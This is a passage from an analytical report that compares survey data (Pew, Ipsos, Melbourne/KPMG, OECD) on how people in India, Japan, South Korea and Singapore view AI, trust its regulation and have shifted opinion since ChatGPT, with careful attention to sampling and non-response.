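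In South Asia, 36% expected mostly harm, so the upper limit on the share of people worried about extinction is higher there. This doesn't show that South Asians are more worried about extinction than East Asians, because "mostly harm" also covers lost jobs, surveillance and unfair decisions. In 2019, far more people worldwide chose that answer for GM foods than for AI.

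## Pew's telephone and face-to-face survey of 2025

The World Risk Poll last asked about AI in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The most useful probability samples since then come from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It added results from a June survey of 5,023 Americans, so its comparisons cover 25 countries.

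In Japan, interviewers dialled telephone numbers at random and spoke to 1,006 adults, about three-quarters of them on mobile phones and the rest on landlines. In South Korea, they spoke to 1,042 adults, all on mobile phones. In India, they visited homes in 350 villages and city wards and interviewed 3,545 adults in twelve languages. The Indian survey excluded five north-eastern states, two island territories, and places that bad weather or insecurity made inaccessible (Pew Research Center, *Country-Specific Methodology*, 2025).

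The Indian sample is more than three times as large as either of the other two but only slightly more precise, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, compared with 3.7 in Japan and 3.9 in South Korea. Interviewers questioned several people in each village or ward, and neighbours tend to be alike, so each extra interview there adds less information than one elsewhere. Pew also interviewed extra people in majority-Muslim areas and then gave their answers less weight, which reduces precision somewhat. Clustering and weighting together multiply the sampling variance by 3.2, so the sample of 3,545 people is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100 (3,545 / 3.2).

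### Excitement, concern and an equal mix

Interviewers described AI as technology that learns tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked how much respondents had heard or read about it. They then asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made people feel. Respondents could say they were more excited than concerned (Pew calls this group "mainly excited"), more concerned than excited ("mainly concerned"), or equally concerned and excited. In the table, "no answer" covers people who refused to answer or said they did not know.

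| Country, 2025 | Mainly excited | Mainly concerned | Equally both | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 22% | 16% | 61% | 1% |
| Japan | 16% | 28% | 55% | 1% |
| India | 16% | 19% | 39% | 26% |
| United States | 10% | 50% | 38% | 1% |
| Median of 25 countries | 16% | 34% | 42% | 3% |

South Korea had the smallest share of people mainly concerned about AI in the survey, followed by India. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) ranked both countries among the least worried. eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact* described people there as more optimistic about AI's potential benefits, but the survey question did not mention benefits, and Indians were no more likely to be mainly excited than people in Japan or in the median country surveyed.

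South Korea and Israel were the only countries surveyed where more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned about AI. South Korea's 6-point gap is just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, since the margin of error for that difference is about 5 points.

Most South Koreans (61%) chose "equally concerned and excited", the highest share in the survey, followed by Japan's 55%. People who chose this answer could have had strong hopes and strong fears, or little of either, and Pew did not ask how strong the feelings were. Together with those who were mainly concerned, they made up 77% of South Koreans, 83% of Japanese and 88% of Americans. South Korea and the United States differ by 11 points on this combined share, but by 34 points on the share who were mainly concerned.

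According to a Russian news summary of Pew's 2025 survey, АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), South Korea was again one of the few countries where more people were mainly excited about AI in daily life (21%) than mainly concerned. Yet 76% of South Koreans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, a share that only Australia matched. Since fewer than 21% were mainly concerned, more than half of South Koreans must have expected a net loss of jobs without being mainly concerned.

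The question is an even weaker guide to views on catastrophic risk. Like the questions in the online polls, it is about daily life, and it followed a description of AI that mentioned only mundane abilities, such as speech recognition. The World Risk Poll's description included machines that make decisions on their own, which are closer to the AI that people fear might escape human control.

### The Indians who gave no opinion

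In India, a weighted 26% of the 3,545 respondents did not answer the question about excitement and concern. This was the highest share of any country in the survey, followed by Turkey and Nigeria at 20% each. In Japan and South Korea, the share was 1%.

The 19% of Indians who were mainly concerned are a share of all respondents, including those who gave no answer. Among the 74% who did answer, 26% were mainly concerned, 22% were mainly excited and 53% were equally both. The same calculation barely changes the figures for Japan (28% mainly concerned) and South Korea (16%). Indians who answered were about as likely to be mainly concerned as the Japanese, and clearly more likely than South Koreans. In the unadjusted figures, India seems to resemble South Korea.

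Leaving out the people who gave no answer means assuming they would have answered like everyone else. Without that assumption, the share of Indians who are mainly concerned about AI could be anywhere from 19% to 45%, and the top of that range would match Canada's share. The extremes are unlikely, and many of these people probably had no feelings about AI to report. But giving no answer doesn't indicate confidence in AI, so India's low figure can't support the claim that Indians are relaxed about it.

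The answers on awareness help to explain the silence.

| Country, 2025 | Heard or read a lot about AI | A little | Nothing at all | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 53% | 36% | 11% | 0% |
| South Korea | 21% | 57% | 21% | 1% |
| India | 14% | 32% | 35% | 19% |
| United States | 47% | 48% | 5% | 0% |

Only 46% of Indians said they had heard or read at least a little about AI, but 74% said how its growing use made them feel. At least 28% of the sample, or more than a third of those who gave an opinion, therefore did so without having reported any knowledge of the subject. They could rely on the interviewer's one-sentence description of AI, and some may have been reacting to new technology in general.

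Lack of knowledge cannot be the whole explanation, though. In Indonesia, where interviewers also visited people at home, 43% had heard nothing about AI, but only 5% gave no answer when asked how they felt about it. Interviewers may accept "don't know" more readily in some countries, and people may differ in how willing they are to say it. Only about 6% of Indians gave no opinion when asked whether they trusted India to regulate AI, a question people can answer from their view of the government.

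The share of Indians who give no answer can also change considerably between surveys. In notes to its results on views of China, Pew Research Center (2025) warned that some of its 2023 Indian data cannot be compared directly with its 2025 data for this reason. If more Indians answer in a later survey, the shares who are concerned and excited could both rise without anyone changing their mind.

Of the three meanings of discounting, India's low awareness of AI is relevant mainly to how often people think about extinction risk. In early 2025, at least a third of Indian adults had never heard of AI. They presumably never think about human extinction from it, and they cannot have judged it improbable or decided that other problems deserve more attention.

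### Age, education and awareness

Young adults had heard more about AI than older people in all three countries, but the size of the gap varied greatly.

| Heard or read a lot about AI | Ages 18–34 | Ages 35–49 | Ages 50 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 77% | 65% | 39% |
| South Korea | 52% | 23% | 6% |
| India | 19% | 11% | 9% |

Most South Koreans did not follow AI closely, despite the country's reputation for enthusiasm about it. Only 6% of those aged 50 and over had heard a lot about AI, a smaller share than in India. Young Indians had heard less about it than older Japanese people had. In India and South Korea, older people were also less likely than the young to answer the question.

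In Japan, 38% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 16% of those aged 35 to 49 and 14% of those under 35. Pew found no significant difference between young and old in South Korea or India. Japanese people under 50 were about as likely to be mainly concerned as South Koreans overall, so the gap between the two countries comes largely from older Japanese.

Pew describes the effect of education only in general terms and gives no figures for the three countries. In most countries, people with more education had heard more about AI, and in about half of them people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned. Pew sets the dividing line between the two groups according to national income, so someone who has completed upper secondary school counts as more educated in India but less educated in Japan or South Korea.

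In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited about it, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little. Given the national figure of 22%, the share among everyone else must have been roughly 14%. The 20-point difference is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that learning about AI makes South Koreans more excited about it, because people who already like a technology read more about it. Those who had heard a lot were also much younger than the rest, and their age may account for some of the excitement.

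Comparisons between countries also suggest that there is no simple link between knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it. In Japan, 53% of people had heard a lot about AI, the highest share in the survey, but a smaller share were mainly excited about it than in South Korea. Americans had heard nearly as much and were far more concerned. A lack of awareness therefore does not explain Japan's limited enthusiasm. Fewer than half of the Japanese respondents in Google's survey had used an AI tool, so many of them probably knew about AI mainly from the news or from other people.

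### Compared with an online panel

Random sampling helps most in India. In Google's online survey of autumn 2025, 86% of Indian respondents had used an AI tool in the previous year. About six months earlier, fewer than half of Pew's Indian respondents had heard even a little about AI. Awareness probably grew in between, and some people use AI without knowing that it is called AI, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. The online survey mostly covers Indians who already use AI, while Pew's also covers farmers, older people and others who do not.

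Pew found that in every country, people who used the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI, and generally more likely to be mainly excited about it. Online panels contain many such people, so online polls probably overstate both awareness and excitement.

Another advantage is that interviewers could record when someone had no opinion. Online questionnaires often require an answer before showing the next question, so respondents who know nothing about AI have to pick one. On such a form, the 26% of Pew's Indian respondents who gave no answer would have ended up in the other three groups.

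People selected at random can still refuse to take part. The American panel that Pew used for comparison had a cumulative response rate of about 3% after refusals and dropouts over the years. People who agree to a long interview may be more trusting or more interested in public affairs than others, and weighting by age, education and region does not correct for this. As in the World Risk Poll, the difference in survey mode may also explain part of the gap between India and the other two countries.

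The 2025 survey had no questions on catastrophic risk and no Singaporean respondents. Pew added Singapore in 2026, and АПН lists it with Japan among the countries where more than half had heard or read a lot about AI. Younger adults in Singapore and India were more worried than older adults that AI would take jobs, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026).

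## Trust in AI systems, governments and companies

In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 89% of Indians said they trusted India to regulate AI effectively, although fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. People can evidently trust a regulator without having much of an opinion about AI. Polls use the word "trust" for at least three beliefs: that people can rely on an AI system, that a government will regulate AI well, and that companies will behave responsibly with it. Someone may ask a chatbot for medical advice but distrust the company that made it, or think AI is dangerous but seldom worry about it because they expect the government to control it.

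### How the Melbourne study measures trust in AI systems

The most detailed evidence on reliance comes from the University of Melbourne's study with KPMG. Gillespie and colleagues surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries through online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 people in each country. The university and KPMG's Australian and international organisations funded the study, and the academics designed and ran it. KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in one of the main conclusions, that good governance builds trust, but no obvious interest in how India ranks against Japan.

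The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four subjects: AI in general, generative AI, AI that helps doctors diagnose and treat patients, or AI that helps managers hire and promote staff. Respondents then answered seven questions about how willing they were to rely on such a system's output, share information about themselves with it, or simply trust it, on a seven-point scale from completely unwilling to completely willing. Anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" counted as willing to trust AI. By this measure, 46% of people across the 47 countries were.

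Across all countries, 52% were willing to trust medical AI, compared with 42% to 45% for the other three subjects. A national trust score therefore combines views on quite different systems, and a poll only about chatbots or only about medicine could produce a different figure.

The study also asked whether AI systems deserve trust, separating competence from safety. About 65% of people thought AI gave accurate and useful output, but only 52% thought it was safe, secure and ethical. The same difference appeared in every country. People can therefore be willing to rely on AI for a task while doubting that it is safe, so a trust score is a limited measure of fear of catastrophe.

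### Benefits, risks and safeguards in the four countries

In the table, expected benefits and concern about risks are averages on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a very large extent"). The last column combines four statements about whether current laws and safeguards are adequate. The United States is included for comparison.

| Country | Willing to trust AI | Expected benefits | Concern about risks | Benefits outweigh risks | Safeguards adequate |
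|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 76% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 55% | 73% |
| Singapore | 50% | 3.4 | 3.5 | 47% | 52% |
| South Korea | 44% | 3.6 | 3.5 | 49% | 37% |
| Japan | 28% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 41% | 23% |
| United States | 41% | 3.1 | 3.4 | 35% | 29% |

Only Nigerians were more willing to trust AI than Indians, and only Finns were less willing than the Japanese. India and Japan differ less in their average scores than in these percentages. On the seven-point trust scale, India averaged 5.2, just above "somewhat willing", and Japan averaged 3.5, about halfway between "somewhat unwilling" and neutral. The Indian sample was unusual in that 87% had a university degree.

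South Koreans were about as willing to trust AI as Americans, although they were much more excited about AI products in the Ipsos AI Monitor. They differed from Americans more in the benefits they expected. The Japanese expected the same benefits as Americans and were less concerned about the risks, but they trusted AI much less, so trust evidently depends on more than expected benefits and concern about risks.

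Concern about risks varied little between these countries. In India, Gillespie and colleagues found that 94% expected benefits from AI and 78% were at least moderately concerned about negative outcomes. Only 22% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, so most of the concerned respondents must have thought the benefits were at least as great.

India was the only country where fewer than half (48%) agreed that AI needs regulation, compared with at least 57% everywhere else. Most Indians said there was already too much AI regulation, but they still supported some forms of it. In India, 87% wanted laws and other action against AI-generated misinformation, and at least 60% in every country supported international regulation of AI. When respondents to Google's survey had to choose, most Indians preferred protective regulation to innovation. Many Indians may have disagreed that regulation "is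 needed" because they thought existing rules were enough.

Few people seem to have based their opinion of AI safeguards on knowledge of them. In India, 73% considered the safeguards adequate but only 41% said they knew of any law, regulation or policy on AI, so at least 32% considered the safeguards adequate without knowing of any such rule. In Singapore, the figures were 52% and 24%, so at least 28% did the same. Awareness was below 17% in Japan and South Korea.

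Respondents also rated their confidence that various institutions would develop and use AI in the public interest. More than 90% of Indians had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, compared with 64% of people in advanced economies. In the countries with the most confidence in their government, which included India and Singapore, 65% to 90% of people had at least moderate confidence in it. Japan was among the countries where half or more had little confidence in their government, and South Korea was in neither group. Overall, people were most confident in universities and healthcare institutions, with 78% in advanced economies and 88% in emerging ones having at least moderate confidence in them.

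### Trust in one's own country or government to regulate AI

Pew asked how much people trusted their own country, the United States, the European Union and China to regulate AI effectively. The figures combine "a lot of trust" and "some trust", except in the second column.

| Respondents in | Trust own country | Trust own country a lot | Trust the United States | Trust the European Union | Trust China |
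|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89% | 71% | 64% | 44% | 27% |
| South Korea | 55% | 11% | 58% | 53% | 21% |
| Japan | 41% | 7% | 41% | 43% | 7% |

In India, 89% of people trusted their own country, the highest share in the survey and well above the median of 55%. Their trust in China was low, so they did not simply trust every country. South Koreans trusted their own country about as much as they trusted the United States, and most of those who trusted South Korea did so only to some extent. Japanese opinion was almost evenly split, with 41% trusting Japan, 39% having little or no trust in it, and the rest unsure.

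At most 46% of the Indian sample had reported hearing anything about AI, so at least 43% of the sample trusted India to regulate a technology they had not reported hearing of, and at least 25% trusted it a lot. These people may have been expressing confidence in the government or pride in the country, since they can hardly have been judging India's AI policy.

Ipsos asked a similar question in 2025, about whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, 81% of Singaporeans did, compared with an average of 54% across countries and 31% in the United States, the lowest share in any country surveyed. Japan and South Korea were between the American and Singaporean figures, and so was India, since Stanford HAI describes Southeast Asian countries as the leaders. India's figure was therefore at least 8 points lower in the Ipsos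 survey than in Pew's.

Wording is a more likely cause of the difference than timing, because Ipsos ran its survey while Pew's was under way. Pew asked about India by name, while Ipsos asked about "my government". An Indian who voted for the opposition might trust the country, including its courts and civil servants, but not the party in power. Pew also asked about India alongside three foreign powers, which may have encouraged people to side with their own country.

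The samples differed too. Pew's included villagers, while Ipsos' Indian sample came from better-off urban households. Villagers may trust the state more than better-off city dwellers do, or know less about its record on technology. Pollsters would need to put the same question to both kinds of sample to tell these explanations apart.

Trust in a government to regulate AI also depends partly on what people expect it to do in the future, so it can be higher than satisfaction with the current rules. In the Melbourne study, 52% of Singaporeans considered existing safeguards adequate. A few months later, 81% told Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Some Singaporeans probably expect their government to do more than it has done so far.

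### Companies and personal data

People trust companies somewhat less than governments. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that 48% of people across 30 countries trusted that companies using AI would keep their data safe, while 54% trusted their government to regulate AI.

The 2026 AI Monitor asked about companies again. The table compares trust in companies to protect personal data with excitement about AI products in the same survey. The last column is the excitement percentage minus the trust percentage, which is the smallest possible share of people who were excited but did not express this trust.

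| Country, 2026 | Excited about AI products | Trust companies to protect personal data | Excited without this trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 79% | 74% | At least 5% |
| Singapore | 61% | 52% | At least 9% |
| South Korea | 74% | 36% | At least 38% |
| Japan | 47% | 30% | At least 17% |

At least half of the South Koreans who were excited about AI products did not say they trusted companies with their data (38 of 74), so South Korean enthusiasm can't come mainly from trust in the companies that use AI. But in India, excitement and trust in companies were both very high. Indians' confidence in big technology companies was also very high in the Melbourne study.

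The AI Monitor's question covers only the protection of personal data. South Koreans' trust in ChatGPT was above the international average in Morning Consult's ratings from about the same time, so they can think well of an AI product without believing that companies in general protect data. A question about whether AI companies would delay a dangerous product, or tell the public about a serious accident, would be more relevant to catastrophic risk. People who distrust companies with personal data may have more reason to worry about this, but the AI Monitor's question does not measure whether they do.

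### Little danger, or a state that will handle it?

A public might seem calm about AI because people think harm is improbable, or because they trust the state to deal with it. The difference is important for claims that people discount AI risk, since in the second case they may consider a risk real and serious but seldom think about it. Their calm would then depend on their confidence in the state.

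Confidence in the state explains the calm about AI in India and Singapore better than a belief that AI poses little danger. In the Melbourne study, Indians' concern about risks averaged 3.4, the same as in the United States, but 73% of Indians considered the safeguards adequate, compared with 29% of Americans. Singaporeans were slightly more concerned than Americans and much more confident in the safeguards.

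In Japan, by contrast, only 23% of people considered the safeguards adequate, yet average concern was 3.1, tied with China's as the lowest of the 47 countries. If the Japanese are calm about AI, trust in regulation is not the reason, but it is unclear whether they are calm. In the Melbourne study, 70% said AI made them at least moderately worried and only 37% at least moderately excited, whereas only 31% agreed with the AI Monitor's statement about nervousness. The cut-offs differ, since the 70% includes people who were only "moderately" worried. Excluding people asked about generative AI, the Melbourne study's average level of worry was 3.1 out of 5 in Japan, 3.0 in South Korea and the United States, 2.9 in Singapore and 2.8 in India.

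Neither explanation fits South Korea well. South Koreans were as concerned as Singaporeans, but only 37% considered the safeguards adequate. Yet they expected more benefits than Singaporeans, Japanese or Americans. Perhaps many South Koreans see the dangers, doubt that they are fully under control, and still think AI is worth having. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) suggests a related explanation for emerging economies such as India, where AI may offer people greater relative benefits and opportunities. Indians' high hopes for AI could account for some of the calm that their trust in the state seems to explain.

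In both South Korea and Japan, Pew found that people who were more excited about AI were also more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Among South Koreans, 66% of those who were mainly excited trusted their country to do so, compared with 55% of those who were equally excited and concerned and 40% of those who were mainly concerned. In Japan the shares were 52%, 42% and 32%. This pattern is consistent with the explanation that trust in the state makes people less worried about AI. It is better evidence than a comparison of national averages because the same people answered both questions.

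Even so, trust in the state cannot explain why many people are not mainly concerned about AI. In South Korea, 16% were mainly concerned, and 60% of that group, or about 10% of the population, did not say they trusted the country to regulate AI. Since 45% of all South Koreans did not express such trust, about 35% of the population was neither mainly concerned nor trusting. The same calculation gives about 40% for Japan. Many of these people were "equally concerned and excited", so they weren't necessarily calm, but something other than trust in regulation must have kept their concern from outweighing their excitement.

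In India, Pew found no significant difference in trust between people who were mainly excited about AI and people who were mainly concerned. Overall, 89% trusted the country to regulate AI, which left little room for a difference. Many Indians who were mainly concerned therefore also trusted it to do so. They made up at least 8% of the sample, since 19% were mainly concerned and only 11% did not express trust.

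The Melbourne study tested what goes with trust in AI across all its respondents, using a statistical model that estimates the importance of several factors at once. Leaving out a constant and the part the model can't explain, its equation for trust is roughly:

trust = 0.62 × institutions + 0.23 × expected benefits + 0.11 × knowledge − 0.08 × perceived risks

The "institutions" factor combines the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate with confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. The four factors explained 79% of the variation in trust. This seems at first to strongly support the view that people are relaxed about AI because they trust institutions rather than because they see few risks.

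However, the institutional factor combines confidence in government with confidence in technology companies, other businesses, universities and healthcare institutions, so it cannot isolate the role of trust in government. One of its statements, that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with the use of AI, is close to a statement of trust in AI itself and must strengthen the link. The influence could also run the other way, since people who already like AI may assume that the rules are fine. Gillespie and colleagues caution that a survey at a single point in time cannot establish cause and effect.

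The 13 risks in the study were problems such as hacking, misinformation, job losses, privacy and bias, and did not include human extinction or loss of control over AI. Indians who trust the state to deal with fraud and false information may not have considered whether it could stop an AI system that had escaped human control.

### Does trust in regulation follow general trust in government?

Some people may answer questions about AI regulation based on their general view of the government. Pew found that in most countries, supporters of the governing party were more likely than others to trust their country to regulate AI. In every country surveyed, people with a favourable opinion of China were more likely to trust China to regulate AI. In Turkey, 55% of those with a favourable view of China did so, compared with 21% of those with an unfavourable view. Few Turks can know much about Chinese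 AI rules, so general political feeling probably explains much of that gap.

In 2025, an OECD survey asked people how confident they were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when they used AI, such as better services, lower costs and fair treatment. The OECD's members are mostly wealthy democracies, and include Japan and South Korea but not India or Singapore. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that, on average across member countries, 35% of people were confident about none of the six outcomes and 22% about five or six. South Korea and Switzerland had notably larger shares of people with positive expectations.

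The OECD found that individuals who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government were not necessarily more optimistic than others. Confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately was by far the strongest of the many possible influences on individuals' optimism that the OECD compared. General trust in the national government also mattered, but less.

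The survey covers governments' own use of AI, so its findings may not fully apply to the regulation of companies. One of the six outcomes, however, is whether humans would keep oversight of AI and the final say in critical areas. Across the member countries, 37% were confident that they would and 36% were not.

If trust in regulation depends partly on who governs, a change of government could alter it even if people think AI is just as dangerous as before. For instance, a fall in India's 89% trust level after an election would not by itself show that Indians had become more afraid of AI.

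## Repeated surveys and the change since ChatGPT

Showing that opinion has changed requires asking similar samples the same question at least twice. Few AI surveys have comparable results from both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The exceptions are the Ipsos AI Monitor and the surveys that Gillespie's team ran with KPMG.

### Five Ipsos waves in Japan, South Korea and Singapore

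The table gives the share who agreed with each of the AI Monitor's three statements about AI products and services. The late 2021 figures come from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), those for 2023 and 2024 from Ipsos (2024), and those for 2025 from Ipsos (2025). Ipsos did not survey Singapore in 2021 and had not yet introduced the statement about excitement.

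| Country and statement | Late 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: nervous | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| Japan: excited | – | 51% | 47% | 46% | 47% |
| Japan: more benefits than drawbacks | 42% | 52% | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| South Korea: nervous | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| South Korea: excited | – | 76% | 73% | 69% | 74% |
| South Korea: more benefits than drawbacks | 62% | 66% | 66% | 67% | 67% |
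| Singapore: nervous | – | 53% | 56% | 58% | 58% |
| Singapore: excited | – | 65% | 64% | 67% | 61% |
| Singapore: more benefits than drawbacks | – | 64% | 66% | 73% | 68% |

Worldwide, nearly all of the rise in nervousness about AI came between late 2021 and mid-2023. Ipsos' *AI is making the world and most Asian markets nervous about job* reports an average increase of 12 percentage points across the 24 countries surveyed both times, a larger increase than for any other AI question. Nervousness rose in every one of those countries, according to Ipsos (2024). From 2023 to 2025 the average stayed between 50% and 53%, although the list of countries changed slightly.

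South Korea fits this pattern. Nervousness there rose by 12 points between late 2021 and mid-2023, fell by 4 in the following year and has not changed since. Over those first 18 months, the share of South Koreans who said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives rose from 62% to 73%. Ipsos ran the 2021 survey about a year before ChatGPT's release, so some of the increase may have come before it.

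Japan does not fit this pattern, since only 3 points of its 11-point rise in nervousness came by mid-2023 and the rest accumulated gradually. The 6-point rise between 2023 and 2025 is too large to be chance, given that Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 Japanese in 2023 and 2,000 in 2025. The share of Japanese who saw more benefits than drawbacks changed more by mid-2023, rising 10 points. Chatbots caught on slowly in Japan, which may be why nervousness also rose slowly.

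In all three countries, excitement about AI was 2 to 4 points lower in 2026 than in 2023, when Ipsos began asking about it, even though AI systems had become far more capable. The share of Japanese respondents who said they had a good understanding of AI was 41% in both late 2021 and 2025.

### Are the latest changes larger than chance?

Between 2025 and 2026, excitement rose by 5 points in South Korea and fell by 6 in Singapore. Ipsos questioned about 500 people in each country in 2025. If it did so again in 2026, the 95% margin of error for Singapore's change from 67% to 61% is:

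1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/500 + 0.61 × 0.39/500) ≈ 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points

Singapore's fall is therefore slightly larger than chance alone would usually produce. South Korea's rise from 69% to 74% is within the 5.6-point margin given by the same formula, so it could easily be due to chance.

The formula assumes simple random samples, which online panels are not. Ipsos gives an interval of plus or minus 5.0 points for a poll of 500 people, compared with 4.4 under the usual formula. If the two margins are widened in the same proportion, they become 6.8 points for Singapore and 6.4 for South Korea, and neither change passes the test. The table also contains 31 changes between consecutive waves, and one or two of them would probably pass a 95% test even if opinion had not moved.

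Pew's surveys, which word the question differently, show no sign of a surge in excitement in South Korea. The share who were mainly excited barely changed between the 2025 survey and the next one.

Other answers in Singapore also became less favourable. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks fell by 5 points, and the share who trusted companies using AI to protect their personal data fell from 64% to 52%, a drop well beyond the margin of error. But the same respondents gave all these answers, so one unusual sample could have shifted them together. 2025 may have been the unusual year, because Singapore's 2026 figures are close to those of 2024, when 64% were excited, 66% saw more benefits and 56% trusted companies with their data. One year's fall is not enough to show that Singaporeans are turning against AI.

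The earlier waves also help explain why South Koreans were much more hopeful about jobs in Google's survey than in the 2026 AI Monitor. In the spring 2025 AI Monitor, about six months before Google's survey, the share who expected AI to improve the job market was already 14%, while 53% expected the job market to get worse. Unless South Koreans became much more hopeful for a few months and then changed their minds, the difference must come from the questions or the samples.

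### India's 14-point rise in nervousness

Nervousness about AI products rose more in India between 2024 and 2025 than in any other country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's AI Index. The share of people who said these products made them nervous rose 14 points, from 51% to 65%, while the share who were excited rose only 2 points, from 63% to 65%. Ipsos surveyed about 2,200 people in India in 2025, so the rise in nervousness is not plausibly due to chance.

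The increase was only 7 points since 2023, when 58% of Indians said they were nervous. The figure dipped in 2024 before it jumped.

Part of the jump also came from people who had previously given no opinion. The share of Indians who neither agreed nor disagreed that AI products made them nervous fell from 18% in 2024 to 10% in 2025. It also fell for the statement about excitement, as the table shows.

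| India | Agree | Disagree | Neither | Agree, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous, 2024 | 51% | 31% | 18% | 62% |
| Nervous, 2025 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 72% |
| Excited, 2024 | 63% | 20% | 17% | 76% |
| Excited, 2025 | 65% | 26% | 9% | 71% |

Among Indians with an opinion, nervousness rose by 10 points and excitement fell by about 5. The small increase in excitement that the AI Index reports therefore came from more people having an opinion, not from opinion becoming more favourable. More Indians may have learned enough about AI to answer, or interviewers may have become less willing to accept a non-answer.

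The 2026 AI Monitor gives no earlier figures for India, where Ipsos had changed its sample. In 2023 and 2025, about 1,800 of the 2,200 Indian respondents answered face to face and came from a broad range of urban households. The 2026 respondents were affluent internet users. The sample had also changed between late 2021 and 2023, because the late 2021 respondents had all answered online. Of those respondents, 53% were nervous and 71% saw more benefits than drawbacks.

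The new sample could account for the entire apparent rise in Indian enthusiasm between 2025 and 2026. Excitement rose from 65% to 79%, the share who see more benefits than drawbacks from 67% to 80%, and the share who expect AI to improve the economy from 49% to 65%, while nervousness fell by 2 points. The first three measures moved by no more than 6 points in Japan, South Korea or Singapore that year. Ipsos' *Trust and transparency emerge key cornerstones of AI usage among Indians* (2025) described Indians as equally excited and nervous, but a year later the company's Indian branch said that excitement was outpacing anxiety.

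The AI Index also reports a larger rise in optimism worldwide than Ipsos does. According to Stanford HAI, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, but Ipsos puts the 2025 average at 56%. China, which is in Stanford HAI's data but not in Ipsos' report, cannot explain the difference. Even if everyone in China had agreed, adding it to Ipsos' 30 countries would raise the average to less than 58%.

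### The Melbourne team's surveys of 2022 and 2024–25

Gillespie's team, then at the University of Queensland, surveyed 17 countries in late 2022, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India, just before ChatGPT's release. The table compares the national results from that survey, published in *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2023), with those from the team's survey of November 2024 to January 2025.

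| Country | Willing to trust AI, 2022 | 2024–25 | Benefits outweigh risks, 2022 | 2024–25 | Safeguards adequate, 2022 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 76% | 69% | 55% | 80% | 73% |
| Singapore | 45% | 50% | 59% | 47% | 53% | 52% |
| South Korea | 31% | 44% | 48% | 49% | 17% | 37% |
| Japan | 23% | 28% | 42% | 41% | 13% | 23% |

Gillespie and colleagues drew a new sample for each survey, so the results show how national opinion shifted but not which individuals changed their minds. Each survey included about 1,000 people per country, so a change of roughly 4 percentage points or less could be due to chance.

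Trust rose by more than that everywhere except India, but the 5-point increases in Singapore and Japan are weak evidence of a real change. A different mix of AI uses in the questions, or a different cut-off for counting someone as willing, could shift a national score by a few points. South Korea's 13-point rise is more likely to be real. The share of South Koreans who considered safeguards adequate also more than doubled, which fits the team's finding that confidence in institutions is associated with trust in AI.

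Indians were as willing to rely on AI as before, but they had become warier. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell by 14 points. Gillespie and colleagues report that the share concerned about the risks rose from 67% to 78%, while the share who expected benefits barely changed, from 96% to 94%. The Ipsos AI Monitor's face-to-face interviews also found growing nervousness in India at about the same time. Gillespie's sample was mostly university graduates, while Ipsos interviewed a wider range of city dwellers, so their agreement makes it more likely that unease in India really grew.

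In the earlier survey, 59% of South Koreans, 55% of Japanese, 49% of Singaporeans and 46% of Indians were worried about AI in 2022. The Japanese figure for 2024–25 was 70%, including people who were only moderately worried. If the 2022 figure also included them, worry in Japan rose by 15 points while excitement fell from 40% to 37%. Japanese nervousness about AI also rose slowly in the AI Monitor.

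The later results for the other three countries are averages on a five-point scale, which are hard to compare with percentages. With India's average of 2.8, anywhere from about 27% to 90% of people could have been at least moderately worried, depending on how strongly the worried people felt, so the average does not show whether the share had risen from 46%.

Singapore's results conflict. In the surveys by Gillespie's team, the share who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell by 12 points between late 2022 and the turn of 2025. In Ipsos' AI Monitor, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points between mid-2023 and spring 2025. The dates differ by a few months, and 2025 may have been an unusually favourable year in Ipsos' data, but the wording probably matters too. Ipsos asks about "products and services" and their "drawbacks", which could be as minor as a chatbot's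 mistakes. Gillespie's team asks about the "risks" of AI, which prompts people to think about what might go wrong. Singaporeans who found chatbots more useful but grew more worried about where AI was heading could have answered more positively in Ipsos' survey and more negatively in Gillespie's.

### AI use grew much faster than excitement

AI use has grown over the same period. S&P Global's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) found that 79% of online adults in South Korea had used AI tools in the past year, nearly double the share in 2024. In India the figure was 86%, also up since 2024. Among Indian users, 46% use AI every day and 44% pay for at least one tool. In South Korea, 34% of users pay.

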